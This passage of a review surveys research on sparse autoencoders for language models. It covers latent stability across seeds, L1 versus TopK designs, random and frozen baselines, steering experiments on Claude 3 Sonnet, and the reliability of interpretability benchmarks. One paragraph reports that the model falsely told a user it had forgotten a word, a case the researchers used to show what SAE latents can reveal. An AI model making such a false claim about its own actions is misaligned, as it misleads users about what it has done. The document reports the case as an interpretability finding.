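Suvorikova and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, which they call its energy, and find the way to move all the energy from one dictionary to the other over the smallest total distance. Latents that fire together count as close. Two TopK autoencoders trained on a tiny language model each had a latent for words like "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy, a difference that a one-to-one match would not show.

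### A new random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same latent in the other SAE, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

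The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique no matter how many SAEs were trained.

Many of the unmatched latents seemed meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its firing well. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE would probably not have found the latent for country names in citations.

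Overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew or more latents could be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports less stability with more active latents. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

### L1 autoencoders repeat more of their latents

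These low figures come from designs that cap the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose report that on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 loss, both ReLU and Gated, shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, had already compared L1 SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 Small and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. Their test was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignored the encoder.

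Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed comparison. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights between runs, and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
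|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 autoencoders had unit-length decoder vectors, so their loss has the same minima as the April 2024 objective if we ignore an extra term that revives dead latents.

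The L1 autoencoders also reconstructed less well, and Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But poorer reconstruction can't fully explain L1's stability, because the TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents explains about as much variance as the L1 autoencoder with 91, yet has about nine times the share of unstable latents. L1 also remained the most stable design when the researchers raised or lowered the matching threshold.

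On GPT-2, someone who studies a latent in one L1 autoencoder can expect to find a similar one in most retrained copies. If disagreement between seeds counts against TopK, this agreement must count in favour of L1. The L1 objective is therefore not worse than its successors in every respect.

The result may not hold everywhere, since all three comparisons used GPT-2. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* includes L1 autoencoders with 1,568 latents trained directly on images of handwritten digits. With unit-length decoder vectors and encoders that started as copies of the decoders, 48% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but fewer than 2% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter test across three seeds. The experiment shows that an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee repeatable latents, although it used pixels rather than language-model activations.

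An L1 penalty breaks some of the ties that TopK leaves between equally good reconstructions, which makes runs agree whether or not the latents it favours are the true ones. Stability can also be a poor guide to recovery when comparing designs. TopK and BatchTopK have almost identical stability in the table, but only TopK recovered the features in one of the synthetic experiments described earlier.

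### More data and smaller weights

Some disagreement could come from too little training. Gerasimov and colleagues extended their TopK runs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns* tests the effect of the amount of data separately. It trains SAEs on different amounts of activation data from Gemma 2 2B, all for the same number of steps, and compares each with an SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens.

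| Tokens | L1, latents shared with the reference | BatchTopK, latents shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

SAEs needed far less data to approach the reference's reconstruction quality than to learn similar latents, so an SAE can perform like the reference while using many different directions. L1 SAEs again agree more than BatchTopK SAEs, but the two probably weren't compared at equal sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160 active latents, while some of the L1 SAEs in the same study had around a thousand.

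The runs also seem to have shared their starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent weights. If the starting weights were shared, the percentages overstate how much two independent runs would agree. Gemma Scope has the same problem. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same random seed.

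The paper also proves that dictionaries converge given enough data, but the proof assumes that every minimum of the loss has the same latents and that training reaches a minimum. If the minima have different latents, more data doesn't determine which one training reaches.

Weight regularisation, the extra penalty on weight sizes mentioned earlier, is meant to make features more consistent across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, it raised the share of live latents that met the strict test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left about 90% of the dictionary dead. At 40 active latents per input, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook, who ran the study, suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary,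 but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. On the handwritten digits, where the SAEs did have an L1 penalty, weight regularisation raised the share from under 2% to 22.5% of live latents. Weight regularisation isn't part of the April 2024 objective, so any stability it adds can't be credited to that objective.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues asked whether L1 autoencoders of different sizes find the same latents. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. They compared them by stitching, moving latents from one SAE into another and measuring the change in reconstruction error.

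When they added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one, the reconstruction error usually fell if the latent's highest decoder cosine similarity to any existing latent was below 0.7. They called these latents novel. Above 0.7, the error usually rose because the SAE now supplied the same direction twice. They called these reconstruction latents and used them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. For Gemma Scope SAEs, the dividing line was about 0.4, so 0.7 isn't a natural boundary between old and new information.

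Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

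This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, as we would expect if GPT-2 has more than 768 features at that layer. It doesn't count against the idea that SAEs find true features a few at a time. The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with that idea. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, as in feature splitting, but others closely resembled several of its latents at once.

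Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A model might represent three colours and three shapes as six features. An SAE with six latents can learn these features and represent a blue square with two active latents. An SAE with nine can learn one latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE incurs a lower sparsity penalty but has no separate latent for "blue" or "square".

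The L1 results on GPT-2 are therefore mixed. Retraining at the same width returns most of the same latents, but changing the width replaces some of them with combinations. If the model's features alone determined the latents, a wider SAE would keep the ones a narrower SAE found and add more.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations directly by training a BatchTopK meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their L1 autoencoders. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and reconstructed each direction from about four of them.

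The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, among others. Absorption would produce first-letter parts like these.

A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in directions similar to those of the latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of latents from smaller ones, and that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible units.

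The meta-SAE would also find much the same parts if GPT-2 had its own feature for Einstein, with a direction that overlaps those for "German" and "scientist" because the concepts are related. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remainder could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment therefore shows that the latents have shared parts, but not whether the model or the L1 penalty combined them.

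### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents, those that fail to reappear after retraining, matter less than one would expect from how many there are. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents on GPT-2. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions were also more often about spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

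Removing a set of stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

Less reassuringly, Suvorikova and colleagues found with their energy measure that the disagreement between seeds isn't confined to weak latents. When they repeated their analysis on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories, the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement. The strongest latents, which held half the energy, still accounted for 16–29%.

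A latent can also matter despite a low average effect. A latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would barely change the average prediction loss, but someone looking for that behaviour would need the latent to appear in every run.

Another reply is that different dictionaries describe the same space with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. The main directions of this subspace in one run also described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. The subspace was still large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768, or roughly 450 to 500, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap heavily anyway.

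They tested the explanation on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 features were real, so instability doesn't prove that there are no real features to find. But an SAE can recover the right plane without recovering the features in it, and then the direction claim is false for each of those features.

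Researchers can use repeatability to choose latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents that reappeared most often across runs, built a new dictionary from them and tuned it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK autoencoder, although the tuning made some latents less repeatable again. *Neighbor Crowding* describes a way to filter latents that takes less compute because it needs only one SAE. Six statistics from that SAE ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

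Repeatability seems to depend on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same TopK autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. They report no such control for L1, so some of the L1 autoencoders' much higher agreement might remain even with an untrained model.

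## Interpretability ratings, random baselines and tests of causal use

Two training runs can produce the same latent even if nobody can interpret it and the language model doesn't use it. Researchers test whether a latent is interpretable by examining the text on which it fires. They test whether the model uses it by changing its activation and checking how the model's output changes. The strongest results for the decoder-norm-weighted L1 objective on both tests come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024.

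### The latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, using the April 2024 loss with λ = 5.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic's April note reported fewer than 1% dead latents, but the weighted penalty doesn't prevent dead latents at every scale.

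The researchers examined four latents, which seemed to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent). Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weak ones were less specific. The bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

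Templeton and colleagues chose these four because they were easy to describe. For a fairer sample, they compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents on average. The latents also weren't copies of neurons. For 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

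These ratings mostly measure precision, because they start from text on which the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues say recall was harder to measure. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every version. But they had no systematic way to find text on which a latent should have fired and didn't, which is the kind of failure absorption would cause.

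### Turning latents up and down

The researchers used steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs, to test whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

They tested a latent for errors in code more thoroughly. It fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs. When they set the latent to three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

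Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the addition. Setting it to five times its maximum made the model answer 3 when asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

The researchers had based their descriptions only on when the latents fired, so the steering results are independent evidence for those descriptions. The results also support part of the claim about causal use, since later layers respond to these directions in the expected way. But steering set the activations several times higher than any the latents normally reach, so the results don't show what the latents do in ordinary text.

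An ablation experiment came closer to normal conditions. The prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. The researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how this changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two most important latents responded to a desire to be alone and to sadness. When the researchers ranked latents by average activation instead, the latent for wanting to be alone came first, followed by latents for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone". The sadness latent was no longer in the top three. How strongly a latent fires is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it affects the model's output.

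### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five most active latents. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for a 50% chance of having its own latent.

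An SAE's reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. In the researchers' example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But the dependence on frequency suggests that the training text helps determine which latents an SAE finds. The researchers couldn't tell whether frequency in the SAE's training data or in the language model's mattered, because the two were very similar.

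Larger dictionaries added new concepts and split old ones. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake latents in the larger SAEs had no counterpart in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expect finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the language model. They also believe shrinkage significantly harms their SAEs, regardless of how many latents they have.

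### Harder tests of a description

A description based only on a latent's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that latents in L1 autoencoders had significantly lower interpretability scores on random text than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating text. The latents still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers.

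In August 2024, Anthropic described two tests that make the choices harder:

- In the contrastive test, a model is asked for two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The test uses latents that fire on only one of the sentences. Claude sees other text on which the latent fires and predicts which sentence activated it.
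- In the sort test, Claude sees the text that most strongly activates each of two latents, then decides which latent a new piece of text is more likely to activate.

Guessing would give 50% on either test. The contrastive test can reveal gaps that ordinary ratings miss. Anthropic gives the example of a "flower" latent that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Someone who knew only that the latent was about flowers couldn't predict which sentence had activated it.

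Anthropic used these tests to compare its standard L1 autoencoders with newer designs that address shrinkage. The standard SAE had about 260,000 latents and trained on 400 million tokens from a medium-sized model. At a given squared error, the newer designs did better than the L1 autoencoders, but the differences among the newer designs were too small to interpret.

Anthropic had chosen its metrics partly because they improved when the loss of an L1 autoencoder fell. This assumes that a lower loss means better latents, which is part of what an independent test should establish. But there is no obvious reason why choosing metrics this way would make L1 do worse. Matching the SAEs on squared error does put L1 at a disadvantage, because shrinkage adds to that error. An L1 autoencoder needs a lower λ to compensate, which leaves more latents active, and the extra weak activations may be harder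 to interpret. That would fit Anthropic's earlier hand ratings, which left out the weakest activations and found no difference between designs.

### Latents from an untrained language model

High interpretability scores might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores and reconstruction measures were similar to those for trained models.

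One likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of its input. Every occurrence of "bridge" enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers process it consistently. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "bridge", and a language model can describe that latent accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

A high average score therefore isn't enough to show that an SAE has found features the language model learned. The comparison with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't solve this problem, because latents from random networks can also be easier to interpret than neurons.

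But similar average scores don't mean that the latents are equally meaningful. No single word marks a bug in code, so a random network seems unlikely to produce a latent that responds to bugs in three programming languages and ignores an English typo. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, as well as comparing them with latents from random networks. Repeatability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, at least for TopK autoencoders on GPT-2.

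Because this experiment varies the language model and not the SAE's training objective, it tests the scores rather than the L1 penalty.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Instead of randomising the language model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises part of the SAE. If an SAE with random directions scores as well as one that has learned them, a high score can't show that the learned directions are right. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. There were three partly random versions:

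- The frozen decoder keeps random decoder directions, but the encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps random templates, while the thresholds and the decoder are free to learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on an average input. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier can detect concepts from one or five latents; guessing would score 0.5.

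| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test, RAVEL, swaps some of one city's latent values for another city's. A successful edit changes one fact and leaves others alone, so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

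Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. To produce these scores, GPT-4o-mini described each latent from the text that activated it most, then tried to separate 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones that didn't. Random passages are usually about something else, so a vague description can do well, and a latent's score barely drops if it misses a few rare cases.

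The abstract's claim that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" relies on picking the best baseline for each score. In the table, the frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. Across both language models and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs of each, the other comparisons don't show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

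The causal editing scores also need a different baseline. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails the first half of the test and passes the second. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it. At layer 19, every version scored close to 0.5, including the fully trained one, so we can learn little about any of them from the test at that layer.

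The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest challenge to SAEs, but it is less random than it sounds. The paper calculates that a given feature has almost no chance of lying close enough to a starting direction for the decoder to match it exactly. But a decoder direction can move a long way towards the feature. When its cosine with its starting direction is at the limit of 0.8, it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. By chance, the closest of the 73,728 starting directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. The encoder can also learn when each latent should fire.

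This can't explain the whole result, though. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, a direction could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. A dictionary whose directions are far from any particular feature can therefore still support useful edits, perhaps by combining many latents.

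*Sanity Checks* presents these results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and they don't show that trained SAEs have the wrong latents. The frozen versions used BatchTopK, JumpReLU and TopK. A fully trained ReLU autoencoder, the older design that normally uses an L1 penalty, served as a reference for reconstruction. The soft-frozen SAEs explained about as much variance as it did, so that level of reconstruction doesn't require fully learned directions. It is still unknown how much freezing the decoder would lower an L1 autoencoder's other scores.

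### Removing and doubling a latent

A latent can pass all these tests without being a unit the language model uses. In an April 2024 note, Anthropic tried to test more directly whether a model uses an SAE's latents, with an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer language model. The note doesn't specify the SAE's objective, but another note in the same issue describes SAEs at the same site trained with an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 5.

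The experiment measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text when a latent's activation was either removed or doubled, using text on which the latent was active. If a latent fires at 3 and its decoder vector has length one, removing it moves the model's activation vector by 3 in one direction, and doubling it moves the vector by 3 in the opposite direction.

Any change to the activation vector might make predictions worse, so the experiment also needed controls. One control tested whether removing a latent worsened predictions more than a random change did. Anthropic called this baseline arguably weak, because activation vectors vary more in some directions than others, and SAEs probably concentrate on the directions that matter most. Anthropic also tried a stronger baseline and several more structured changes, making each structured change the same size as the corresponding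 ablation.

Anthropic concluded that the model responds to latents significantly more than expected by chance. It called the results preliminary and said they "generally support" the idea that latents have unusual influence on the output.

This is evidence that SAEs find important directions, but important directions need not be the model's own features. Suppose the later layers use a feature with direction **p**, and a latent has absorbed both that feature and another, **q**, at right angles to it. The latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with **p**, while a random direction in a 512-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.044. If the model's response is roughly linear, a change along the latent's direction will therefore affect the model's use of **p** about 16 times as much as a random change of the same size. The latent easily outperforms the random control even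 though it isn't one of the model's features.

A wrong latent can even have a larger effect than a correct one. If **p** and **q** push the output equally strongly in the same way, moving the activation vector one unit along **p** has an effect of 1, while moving it one unit along the direction halfway between them has an effect of 0.71 + 0.71, about 1.41. We therefore can't tell from the size of the effect whether the SAE has separated the two features.

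To do that, an experiment has to change the parts of a latent separately, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "starts with S" component of the latent for "short". Doing this for every latent would require a list of possible components, which researchers hoped the SAE would provide.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents correspond to a model's features, they should make some practical tasks easier, such as detecting a concept from a few labelled examples. Training an ordinary linear probe means finding the right combination of thousands of activation values, while a probe on SAE latents might need only the one latent for that concept. With plenty of reliable labels, the ordinary probe should do at least as well, because an SAE can't add information to the activation vector. The SAE's advantage should appear when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test data differ from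 the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested these conditions in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that their probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all three. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods, found that steering with SAEs worked less well than prompting or steering with the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems on a safety-related probing task and reduced the priority of its SAE research.

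These results are evidence against SAEs as practical tools, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs recover features, since a dictionary can contain many correct latents and still lack the one a task needs. The three studies compare SAEs with other methods rather than L1 with other training objectives, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from the L1 penalty.

The main argument for SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features meaning "black" and "white", but the model represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. An SAE is trained without labels, so it doesn't depend on researchers choosing the right concepts in advance, as a labelled probe does.

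Researchers found a similar use for SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it falsely claimed that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer, which the researchers say they might not have predicted. Setting that latent to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it.

Templeton and colleagues also made probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find several latents, by subtracting the activation vectors for examples without a concept from those for examples with it. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latent succeeded. This seems to contradict AxBench, which found directions made this way more effective than SAEs. But Templeton and colleagues used very few examples and few case studies,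 and they say it remains to be seen whether the latents' advantage matters in practice.

### How reliable the scores are

Some apparent differences between SAEs are too small for the tests to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran six SAEBench tests five times each on the same JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. From the variation in scores, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

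| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

*Sanity Checks* found a difference of 0.029 in one-latent probing between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder. If its test was about as noisy as Chanin's, that difference is too small to detect reliably from single runs. The sae-probes test is more precise partly because it uses 113 datasets instead of five.

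The last two tests have more serious problems. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased examples, such as a set where every doctor is male, then measures how much removing the most relevant latents reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing latents damages the probe for one category more than the probes for related categories. When these tests removed 500 latents, their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

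He also trained 12 Matryoshka autoencoders, with three random seeds for each of four variants. Differences between the variants were distinguishable from chance variation on only 7 of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. The other three were the sae-probes scores for one and five latents and the combined RAVEL score. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each random seed.

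Chanin applied three of the tests to 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features, to see whether the tests track recovery. Seven of the SAEs had the standard design, for which SynthSAEBench uses an L1 penalty. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and how well the SAEs' decoder directions matched the true features. A test that ranked the SAEs perfectly would have a correlation of 1, and one unrelated to recovery would have a correlation of about 0.

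| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for a single feature (1 or 16) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Eleven of the trained SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of 10 latents, than a perfect SAE built from the true features.

Sparse probing did better, but it can't show that an SAE has recovered its features accurately, because a classifier can detect a feature by combining several latents that don't match it. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected individual features with more than 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between decoder directions and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

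Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because synthetic vectors come with no text to describe and no language model to edit. The standard tests of interpretability and causal editing therefore still have not been checked directly against known features.
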